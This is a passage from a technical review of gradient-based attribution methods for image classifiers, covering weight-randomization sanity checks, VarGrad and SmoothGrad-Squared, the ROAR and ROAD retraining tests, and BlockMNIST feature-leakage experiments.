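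To see whether the new versions were more reliable, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the inputs and the weights, slightly in some runs and severely in others. A reliable test should give stable results after slight disturbances and different ones after severe disturbances. They combined both into a score from 0 to 1 for 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods:

| Version of the test | Average reliability | Best in |
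|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0 of 16 |
| Smooth | 0.62 | 7 of 16 |
| Efficient | 0.65 | 9 of 16 |

The improvements are small, and many are within the variation between repeated runs.

They also randomized the networks starting from the layer nearest the image instead of the output. This made every method's map change more and reduced the differences between methods. The maps from guided backpropagation and the $z^+$-rule, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed clearly. The networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first step in either order.

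Randomizing the layers from the bottom up keeps trained lower layers from preserving a map's shape. But the test then cannot detect a method that ignores only the later layers, because the early filters are random from the first step. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested pass a yes-or-no check for dependence on the weights. That conclusion holds for the weights as a whole, but not for each layer.

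### Competition for pixels

Instead of changing the test, Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the attributions. They noticed that gradient times input maps for different labels highlight many of the same pixels. In their method, the labels compete for each pixel. The chosen label keeps a positive score only if no other label has a higher score there, and a negative score only if no other label has a lower one. All other scores become zero. Here is an example for a picture of a 3:

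| Label | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (chosen) | 4 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | −4 | −2 |
| Map after competition | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing scores across labels makes sense if each label's scores sum to its logit. For gradient times input, this holds exactly in ReLU networks without biases. Gupta and Arora found it roughly true, up to a scaling factor, for a photograph on VGG-19.

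With this change, the VGG-19 map became almost blank as soon as they randomized the output layer, while ordinary gradient times input still showed a bird. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps on VGG-16. On MNIST, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it was more than 98 percent accurate. Gradient times input still showed the digit, but the new method didn't. These results are all example maps, without similarity scores.

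The maps go blank because of the rule itself. When the output weights are random, each of the $k$ labels is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora put the chance that the chosen label keeps a pixel at $1/k$, but the label can also keep a pixel by having the lowest negative score, so the chance is about $2/k$. The label therefore keeps 0.2 percent of its scores with 1,000 classes, 20 percent with ten, and 75 percent with two, so competition has little effect on a classifier with only two outputs.

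Passing the test in this way shows very little. With competition, the useless method that returns the photograph multiplied by the logit passes almost perfectly, although it doesn't identify which pixels matter. In a trained network, the predicted class has the highest logit, so it wins every pixel and the map is the complete photograph. After randomization, the same class has only a 0.2 percent chance of having the highest or lowest logit, and otherwise the map is blank. If the experimenter explained the random network's own top class instead, the map would again be the complete photograph.

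Competition may still improve a map by removing pixels that support every class equally. Gupta and Arora argue that it leaves enough of a trained network's map, because the predicted class usually has a much larger logit than the others. They also estimate that if each label concentrates its scores on a fifth of the pixels, two labels compete for only 4 percent of them. With 999 other labels, though, at least one would compete for nearly every pixel. Gupta and Arora didn't test whether the remaining pixels affect the output more than the removed ones. If they do, that would be better evidence for the method than a blank map from a random network.

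### Results from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated cascading randomization on newer networks. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the fully randomized map from LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of all methods on that network, and a correlation of 0.469 between histograms of gradients. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, the corresponding values for the $\epsilon$-rule were 0.341 and 0.457. These values are far from 1 but not zero, even though no trained weights were left. Sundararajan and Taly got a similar value, using absolute scores, when they multiplied digits by unrelated random vectors.

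The paper also compares the backward calculations themselves. It treats relevance as travelling from the output to the image along random paths, in which the weights and activations determine the probability of each step. For two networks that give a path $\zeta$ the probabilities $P(\zeta)$ and $Q(\zeta)$, the Hellinger distance is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}}$$

$H$ is 0 if all the probabilities are the same in both networks and 1 if the networks share no paths. After the first layer was randomized, $H$ was already close to its value for a fully random network, although the maps still looked partly alike. *Playing the Network Backward* concludes that the calculation changes and the map hides the change, but that the map still fails the test.

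A large distance is weak evidence that a method is faithful. For the LRP version on VGG-16, $H$ was 1.000 even between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network. The distance also depends on the numbering of the hidden units. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged but moves the paths, so $H$ can be large even when a correct attribution should not change.

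*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows how much the choice of similarity measure matters. The model is a small vision transformer for medical images with a built-in attribution map. It computes evidence for each of 196 image patches, and the average determines the class score. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps from before and after for 28 images. The last column shows the overlap between the top-scoring tenth of patches in the two maps, which would be about 0.10 if the maps were unrelated.

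| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Attention rollout follows the transformer's attention weights through its layers, and RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The built-in map and RISE hardly change when the weights are randomized, as measured by cosine similarity, but they change more than any other method in the table when measured by the overlap of the top patches.

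The reason is that both methods' scores are never negative and can be nearly uniform. If two unrelated maps have scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}$$

When the scores vary by only 20 percent around their mean, the measure is 0.96, mostly because both maps are positive everywhere. Angelakis warns against relying on it, but also calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method by all measures. However, Integrated Gradients was the least sensitive method in the table by the overlap of top patches, apart from attention rollout.

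### Which verdicts survive

The evidence still shows that guided backpropagation is largely insensitive to later layers. Its maps for different classes are nearly identical even in a fully trained network, where neither gradient noise nor random weights can be the cause. However, its maps are not independent of the model, because they change with the task and with the early filters. The same applies to deconvolution and the $z^+$-rule. None of this work validates the original result for Guided Grad-CAM, which probably came from faulty code.

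The gradient still passes, because removing noise closed only a small part of the gap between it and the methods that failed. But how much its map changes when the weights are randomized is not evidence that it is better than another method that passes. Grad-CAM also passes, although SSIM and cosine similarity make its maps look more stable than their rankings are.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients have mixed results on this test. The shapes in their maps persist when weights are randomized, largely because both methods multiply by the input, and even a correct map should keep some of its shape while the lower layers are still trained. The signed scores do depend on the weights, so both methods pass if the user keeps the signs.

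It is still unclear whether VarGrad is sensitive to the weights, because neither Hedström and colleagues nor Angelakis included it in their comparisons. Its scores are never negative, so cosine similarity could make it look insensitive to the weights even if its top pixels changed completely. A fair test would compare the ranks or the top pixels, and randomize the later layers separately from the early ones.

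## Gradient variance and the remove-and-retrain test

VarGrad measures how much the model's slope with respect to each feature varies near the input. A linear model's slopes are constant, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero.

### VarGrad and second derivatives

For a smooth function, let $H_{ij}$ be the second derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$. It is the rate at which the slope of feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. If the noise $g$ is small, the slope on a noisy copy is about

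$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + g) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j H_{ij}\, g_j$$

The first term is the same on every copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. The $g_j$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, which leaves

$$E^{\text{Var}}_i(x) \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2$$

VarGrad is therefore approximately the noise variance times the sum of the squared second derivatives in the feature's row of the Hessian. A feature gets a nonzero score if its slope changes with its own value or with another feature's value. In $f = x_1 x_2$, for example, the slope for each feature is the value of the other, so both score $\sigma^2$.

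The ranking can be the reverse of the gradient's. Take $f = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2^2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 3.5:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 3 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 9 | $1 + \sigma^2$ |
| VarGrad | 0 | $\sigma^2$ |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients rank $x_1$ first. VarGrad gives it zero and ranks $x_2$ first at any noise level.

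Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, extended the expansion to higher-order terms. They prove that, for functions with enough continuous derivatives and a large number of noisy copies, VarGrad can be written as a series of squared derivatives of second and higher order, each multiplied by a power of $\sigma$, plus a bounded remainder. No first derivative appears, so they conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient.

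The printed series leaves out products of derivatives of different orders. For example, if the gradient is $x + x^3$, its variance at $x = 0$ is $\sigma^2 + 6\sigma^4 + 15\sigma^6$, but the series gives only $\sigma^2 + 15\sigma^6$. The conclusion still holds, because adding a constant to the gradient changes its value but not its variance.

Their other conclusion, that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient, is harder to accept. They base it on the higher derivatives in SmoothGrad's series expansion. But averaging a gradient over Gaussian noise is a Gaussian blur by definition, and those derivatives are terms in the blur's Taylor expansion around one point. For a gradient of $\cos x$, the series adds up to $e^{-\sigma^2/2} \cos x$, the same wave with a smaller height.

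### Noise in a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units are active. Its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the boundaries between regions, so the small-noise formula gives zero. VarGrad is positive only if the noise moves some copies of the input into another region with a different slope.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth, and point out that a network can approximate any smooth function. That argument is incomplete, because a chain of straight pieces can follow a curve closely while every piece has a second derivative of zero. VarGrad is close to its value for the curve if the noise is wide enough to span many pieces whose slopes follow the slope of the curve, but it is zero if the noise stays within one piece.

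A network with one hidden layer shows what the score then depends on. Let $u_{ji}$ be the weight from feature $i$ to unit $j$, $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output, and $p_j$ the share of noisy copies on which the unit is active. If the units switch on and off independently of one another,

$$E^{\text{SG}}_i = \sum_j v_j u_{ji}\, p_j, \qquad E^{\text{Var}}_i = \sum_j v_j^2 u_{ji}^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)$$

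Units in a real network share the same noise and don't switch independently, so this is only a rough guide. It still explains why VarGrad can be informative even though it contains no gradient term. When a unit switches, the slope changes by the amount the unit contributes when it is on, so large weights produce both large slopes and large changes in slope.

The squares also prevent cancellation. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 5 to each of two units, which have output weights of 1 and −1 and are each active on half the copies. SmoothGrad gives the pixel $2.5 - 2.5 = 0$, and VarGrad gives it 12.5. But a unit that is active on every copy has $p_j = 1$ and adds nothing to VarGrad, however much it affects the output.

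### SmoothGrad-Squared is SmoothGrad squared plus VarGrad

Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the slopes of one feature on $N$ noisy copies and $\bar s$ their mean, which is SmoothGrad. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (s_n - \bar s)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n^2 - 2\bar s \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n + \bar s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n^2 - \bar s^2$$

Moving $\bar s^2$ to the other side gives $E^{\text{SG}^2}_i = (E^{\text{SG}}_i)^2 + E^{\text{Var}}_i$, which is exact for any $N$ if both sides use the same noisy copies. Software that divides by $N - 1$ instead of $N$ makes the variance about 7 percent larger at 15 copies, and separate noise draws add random differences. Both effects vanish as $N$ grows.

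In the example above, the identity gives $9 = 3^2 + 0$ for $x_1$ and $1 + \sigma^2 = 1^2 + \sigma^2$ for $x_2$. The squared mean is the term that VarGrad lacks on a linear model.

### Deleting pixels and training again

A common test of an attribution is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But the classifier never saw images with deleted pixels during training, so the fall may come from the strange images and not from the lost information. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), in work they released in 2018 and published in 2019. It has four steps:

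1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The lower the accuracy, the more information the deleted pixels held.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Their base methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They also tested the square of each method, and each method with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, using 15 noisy copies. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. They count 18 estimators and 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each dataset. Half of the datasets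 were for a reverse test that keeps the top pixels.

Deleting pixels at random reduced accuracy surprisingly little when the network was retrained. With 90 percent of the pixels gone, it still classified 63.53 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.68 percent on clean images. Without retraining, the same deletion cut accuracy to 0.5 percent. About five sixths of that drop therefore occurred because the network had not been trained on images with deleted pixels.

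To check the procedure where they knew the answer, they built a dataset of 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random, $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers, and only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero. Four features therefore carry the signal $z$, and the other twelve carry only noise. Hooker and colleagues used a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features were gone and they began deleting the informative ones.

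VarGrad would not be able to rank the features here, because it gives all 16 features of a linear model a score of zero. The experiment didn't show this because it applied no attribution method and compared only the true ranking, a random one and the reversed one. The gradient might not have reproduced the true ranking either. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, so the best linear model generally puts weight on the twelve useless features to cancel that noise, as with the suppressor variables described earlier. The true ranking describes the information in the data, which the retraining test also measures.

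### Results on three image datasets

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks retrained after removing the top 90 percent of pixels. Lower accuracy is a better result for the method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
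| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Integrated Gradients | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of guided backpropagation | 15.53 | 24.95 | 5.21 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |
| VarGrad of Integrated Gradients | 25.25 | 25.15 | 16.43 |
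| VarGrad of guided backpropagation | 14.93 | 23.88 | 5.20 |

All three base methods did worse than random deletion and the edge filter. Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods trailed random deletion at every level, but their own figures show guided backpropagation beating it by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points on all three datasets when only 10 percent of pixels were removed.

Plain SmoothGrad didn't improve the gradient or Integrated Gradients. On Food-101, accuracy was still 83.14 percent after removing the 90 percent of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad applied to the gradient, compared with 84.54 percent on clean images. Using the single gradient's ranking instead lowered accuracy further, to 78.36 percent. SmoothGrad did improve guided backpropagation, lowering accuracy on Birdsnap from 59.76 to 47.71 percent, but removing 90 percent of pixels at random lowered it even more.

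On Birdsnap, removing the 10 percent of pixels that VarGrad ranked highest cut accuracy to 41.71 percent, lower than removing 70 percent at random. On Food-101, removing VarGrad's top 10 percent reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point more than removing the same share at random, but the gap grew to eight points at 50 percent.

### Why VarGrad does well on images

The table gives no reason to prefer VarGrad to SmoothGrad-Squared. Their scores differ only by the squared mean, which Hooker and colleagues found to be small on many images, and their accuracies are close in most rows. The largest difference is with the gradient on Food-101, where SmoothGrad-Squared is better by seven points. SmoothGrad-Squared takes the same amount of computation and, unlike VarGrad, works on linear models. VarGrad's result is best read as a result for the mean square, which VarGrad approximates when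 slopes vary a lot and have a small mean.

Part of the advantage comes from using unsigned scores. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a method with signed scores loses its positive pixels and keeps its most negative ones. When Hooker and colleagues squared the base methods' scores, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, all three methods became slightly better than random deletion. For guided backpropagation, accuracy improved by 8.43 points at 90 percent removal. This gain was far smaller than the gain from averaging squared scores over noisy copies.

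*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) explains how negative pixels can mislead the test. Suppose wheels are evidence for "truck" and weaker evidence for "car". The test deletes the wheels from photographs of trucks, where they score positive, but can leave them in photographs of cars, where they can score negative. A retrained network can then learn that visible wheels mean "car", even though the attributions were correct. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such shared features carry more information about the class after the deletion than before.

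A feature can have a negative score without being evidence against the class. If a feature raises the logit for "car" by 1 and the logit for "truck" by 3, it lowers the probability of "car", so its attribution for that probability is negative. In an example with Integrated Gradients and 90 percent of features removed, deleting features by magnitude instead of signed score brought accuracy to 6 percent below random deletion.

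Hooker and colleagues' reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels, deletes the rest and retrains, fits this account. In this test, higher accuracy is better. On Birdsnap, keeping only the top 10 percent of pixels as ranked by SmoothGrad of the gradient gave 64.64 percent accuracy. Keeping only the bottom 10 percent, as happens when the top 90 percent is removed, gave 65.02 percent. Keeping a random 10 percent gave about 38 percent. Both ends of the ranking seem informative, as one would expect if the bottom pixels have large negative scores.

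In the reverse test on Birdsnap, with the top 10 percent of pixels kept, the order of the methods was also nearly the opposite of their order when the top pixels are removed. SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients came first in its family with 65.36, followed by plain Integrated Gradients with 62.64, SmoothGrad-Squared with 55.89 and VarGrad with 55.21.

Another part of VarGrad's advantage probably comes from where the deleted pixels are. Hooker and colleagues saw that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so deleting scattered pixels loses little information. If each detail of an image appeared on four neighbouring pixels, deleting half of all pixels at random would preserve about 94 percent of the details, while deleting half of the four-pixel groups would preserve 50 percent.

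Other methods with broad maps also do well. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, with three runs per setting. Objects were still recognizable after they removed the half of the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Removing the half ranked highest by Grad-CAM hid the objects completely, and Grad-CAM did far better on the test. One of their own methods, which gave fine, grainy maps, did worse than Grad-CAM, but a smoother version did better. They suggest that smooth maps do better because removing the pixels they highlight leaves no part of a feature visible.

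Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, tested a method that beat SmoothGrad-Squared. It rests on the fact that the output of a ReLU network is the sum of gradient times input and a similar term for every bias:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

In a convolutional layer, the bias terms form a map of the image. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these maps from all convolutional layers, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. On CIFAR-100 with a nine-layer network, removing the pixels FullGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or the gradient.

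Random scattered pixels are therefore a weak baseline for a map that marks connected regions. A fairer control would delete a random region of similar shape, or the centre of the photograph, where the object often is. Hooker and colleagues used neither control. If one of them came close to VarGrad, VarGrad's lead over random pixels would be better explained by the shape of its maps than by how well they reflect the network.

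The success of guided backpropagation raises the same doubt. It gave the best results of any method on Birdsnap when used as the base method for VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared, although its maps barely depend on the class or on the later layers.

Retraining also means that the test measures what a new network can learn rather than what the original network used. If a photograph has two equally good clues and the original network uses only one, a perfect attribution marks that one. When the marked clue is removed, the retrained network learns the other, and accuracy hardly falls. Srinivas and Fleuret warned of this, and also that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves be a clue.

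### When the shape of the hole gives away the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed how serious that last problem can be. In its simplest example, the class is "left" or "right", depending on where an object lies. A good attribution marks the object, and the test deletes it. The retrained network can still infer the class from the position of the deleted region and be right every time, so the test gives a perfect attribution the worst possible result.

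They describe the effect with mutual information, written $I$, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels and $x'$ the image after the test has filled the gaps. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second only to the extent that the filled image hides the mask. If the fill is one fixed colour, a network can detect which pixels were removed, so the third term is practically zero and all the mask's information affects the result.

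Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 photographs from the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network that saw the full images. A second small network could tell filled pixels from original ones with almost no errors.

To make the fill harder to spot, they set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbours are missing too, they solve a system of linear equations for all the missing values at once. They also add a little random noise, which keeps a network from recognizing the pattern. Removing the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients ranked highest left an accuracy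 of 75.0 percent with the old fill and 67.5 percent with the new one.

The new fill also changed the ranking. The table shows the four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, from best to worst, with retraining and up to half of the pixels removed:

| Fill | Most important pixels removed first | Least important pixels removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
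| Neighbours | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad moved from last place to first, and VarGrad ended up last. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping retraining, and they call this test ROAD, for remove and debias. In their timing, it took 33 seconds per method instead of 65 minutes.

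This is strong evidence that ROAR was unfair to SmoothGrad, but weaker evidence against VarGrad. A leak can only raise the retrained network's accuracy, which makes a method look worse. When Hooker and colleagues removed VarGrad's top 90 percent of pixels from ImageNet, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, so the retrained network got little information from either the remaining pixels or the shape of the gaps. Leakage therefore can't explain VarGrad's result, though it may explain why the other methods did worse than random.

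The two experiments differ in more than the fill, since Rong and colleagues also used small photographs and a smaller network. In their setup, plain Integrated Gradients beat VarGrad even with the old fill. They tested Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, alone and in the three wrappers, but not the plain gradient, so their ranking doesn't include VarGrad in its usual form. In the text, they list VarGrad of guided backpropagation among both the best and the worst methods.

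On Food-101, which has larger images, the neighbour fill gave less consistent results. With retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03, so ROAD's two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking.

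Cai and colleagues give another reason not to change the fill: a test of Integrated Gradients can be biased unless it replaces pixels with the method's own baseline. Hooker and colleagues' test had this problem too, since the baseline was black and the fill was the average colour. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the most important pixels and briefly continue training the original network instead of starting again. They report that training only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, is a hundred times faster than full retraining. Freezing the other layers also keeps the network closer to the original, whose attributions are being tested.

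### Tests since 2025

ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used it on CIFAR-10 to compare a new method with other relatives of Integrated Gradients. Removing the half of the pixels that the new method ranked highest left an accuracy of about 30 percent, the lowest in the comparison. The comparison didn't include VarGrad.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applied the test to tabular data, again without VarGrad. It used census records, with 104 features after encoding, and credit card defaults, with 23. The procedure averages each feature's attribution over the training examples, replaces the top features with their means in every row, and retrains the model. Because the same features are replaced in every row, the mask can't reveal the class. However, the test evaluates only the overall ranking of features, not whether the explanation of any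 single prediction is right.

A weather study suggests that gradient variance could mislead when noise moves the bright areas of a gradient map. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, explained forecasts such as rainfall around Paris by computing gradients on noisy copies of the weather data. The noise changed the prediction by only about 1 percent, but the bright areas still moved. One cause they give is max-pooling, where a little noise can change which value in a window is the largest and so redirect the backward signal.

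They list VarGrad among the methods that don't address this movement. Suppose a bright spot of height $h$ appears at one place on half the noisy copies and at another place on the rest. SmoothGrad gives each place $h/2$, and VarGrad gives each $h^2/4$. If the spot stays in one place on every copy, VarGrad gives it zero. VarGrad would then mark the areas where the explanation is unstable and leave out those where all the copies agree.

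## Datasets with planted features

Experimenters who build a dataset's images themselves can put the class information in a known place and check whether the attributions highlight it. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used this approach in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* to test the assumption that pixels with larger absolute gradients matter more to the prediction. The assumption failed for ordinary networks on a very simple dataset but held for networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image.

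### A digit and an empty block

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square with two diagonals in every image, so it carries no information about the class.

Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-18. Both classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

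The feature leakage hypothesis is that the gradient marks every place where a digit could appear, including places where it appears only in other images. The BlockMNIST-Top dataset was built to test this by always placing the digit in the top block. Gradients of networks trained on these images highlighted only the digit. When the digit was moved to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55 percent, so these networks had learned to use only the top block. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

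They also ran five other methods. The first column of results covers Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and occlusion:

| Training and dataset | Four methods | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, BlockMNIST | both blocks | both blocks, sometimes only the null block |
| Ordinary, BlockMNIST-Top | digit only | digit only, but also the null block on ResNet-18 |
| Adversarial, BlockMNIST | digit only | digit only, but also the null block on ResNet-18 |

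This evidence consists of example maps. Shah and colleagues also counted how many of the top-scoring pixels fell in the null block, but only for the plain gradient. They did not test VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared, and there seems to be no published BlockMNIST result for either.

### Why the gradient marks the wrong block

To explain leakage, Shah and colleagues simplified the data further. Each input has $d$ blocks, and only the first half of them can carry a signal. For every example, chance picks a label $y$ (+1 or −1) and one block $j$ from the first half:

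$$x_j = y\,u + \eta g_j, \qquad x_i = \eta g_i \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

Here $u$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, each $g_i$ is random noise of length at most 1, and $\eta$ is less than $1/(10d)$.

The theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. By an earlier result of Chizat and Bach, if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier. This is a classifier that makes the smallest value of $y f(x)$ in the data as large as possible for a given size of weights. Shah and colleagues prove that one such classifier has the following gradient at every input:

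- The gradient has the same nonzero length on every block in the first half.
- The gradient is zero on every block in the second half.

The gradient therefore identifies the blocks that can carry a signal, but not the one that does.

The reason is easiest to see with ten blocks of one number each and no noise. One of $x_1, \dots, x_5$ is then +1 or −1, and everything else is zero. A network could use separate hidden units for each of the five positions, but a single pair of units that adds them up gives nearly three times the margin for the same size of weights. Apart from a constant factor, the max-margin classifier is

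$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(1 + s) - \text{ReLU}(1 - s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The input affects the output only through the sum $s$, and all five positions affect $s$ equally. The gradient is therefore the same for all five positions, no matter which one holds the signal. Shah and colleagues confirmed this in a trained network with 10,000 hidden units.

The same argument applies to methods they did not test. In this classifier, the five derivatives are also equal on every noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give the five positions equal scores. VarGrad would leak here as much as the gradient does. Gradient times input would not leak, because the other four inputs are zero, but it loses this advantage on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines.

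The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and it shows only that a max-margin classifier with this gradient exists, not that training always finds it.

### What adversarial training changes

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most. The network then learns from the changed image. A budget limits the size of the change.

The classifier that adds up five positions is easy to attack. Suppose $x_3 = 1$, the other inputs are zero, and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering all five positions reduces $s$ from 1 to −0.75, which flips the label. A network that withstands this attack has to ignore small values, as this one does:

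$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\text{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \text{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

After the same attack, the third position contributes 0.95 and the other four contribute −0.05 each. The total is 0.75, so the label is still correct. On the original input, only a unit for the third position is active, and the gradient is zero at the other four positions.

Shah and colleagues prove that this network has such a gradient, but only conjecture that adversarial training produces this network. They state the conjecture for budgets close to 0.5, where it can't be right. With a budget of 0.49, the third position would contribute 0.53 and the other four −0.47 each, so the attack would succeed. The units would need a threshold above one third to resist it. The explanation still holds if the threshold is higher but below 1, because the units would still respond only to the position with the signal.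 In their experiment with a budget of 0.35, the adversarially trained network's gradients highlighted only that position.

Adversarial training produces a different network, so it can't explain an existing classifier. Shah and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered real photographs.

### Keeping the top or the bottom pixels

For real images, Shah and colleagues modified the remove-and-retrain test. Their version, DiffROAR, trains one new network on images that keep only the top-ranked $k$ percent of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked $k$ percent:

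$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top}}(k) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom}}(k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. The researchers averaged five runs for each setting and ranked pixels by the size of the gradient.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
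|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | fully connected | positive at every level | positive and larger |
| Fashion MNIST | fully connected | no better than random | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative below about 40 percent | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten groups of ImageNet classes) | ResNet-18 | negative below about 40 percent | positive |

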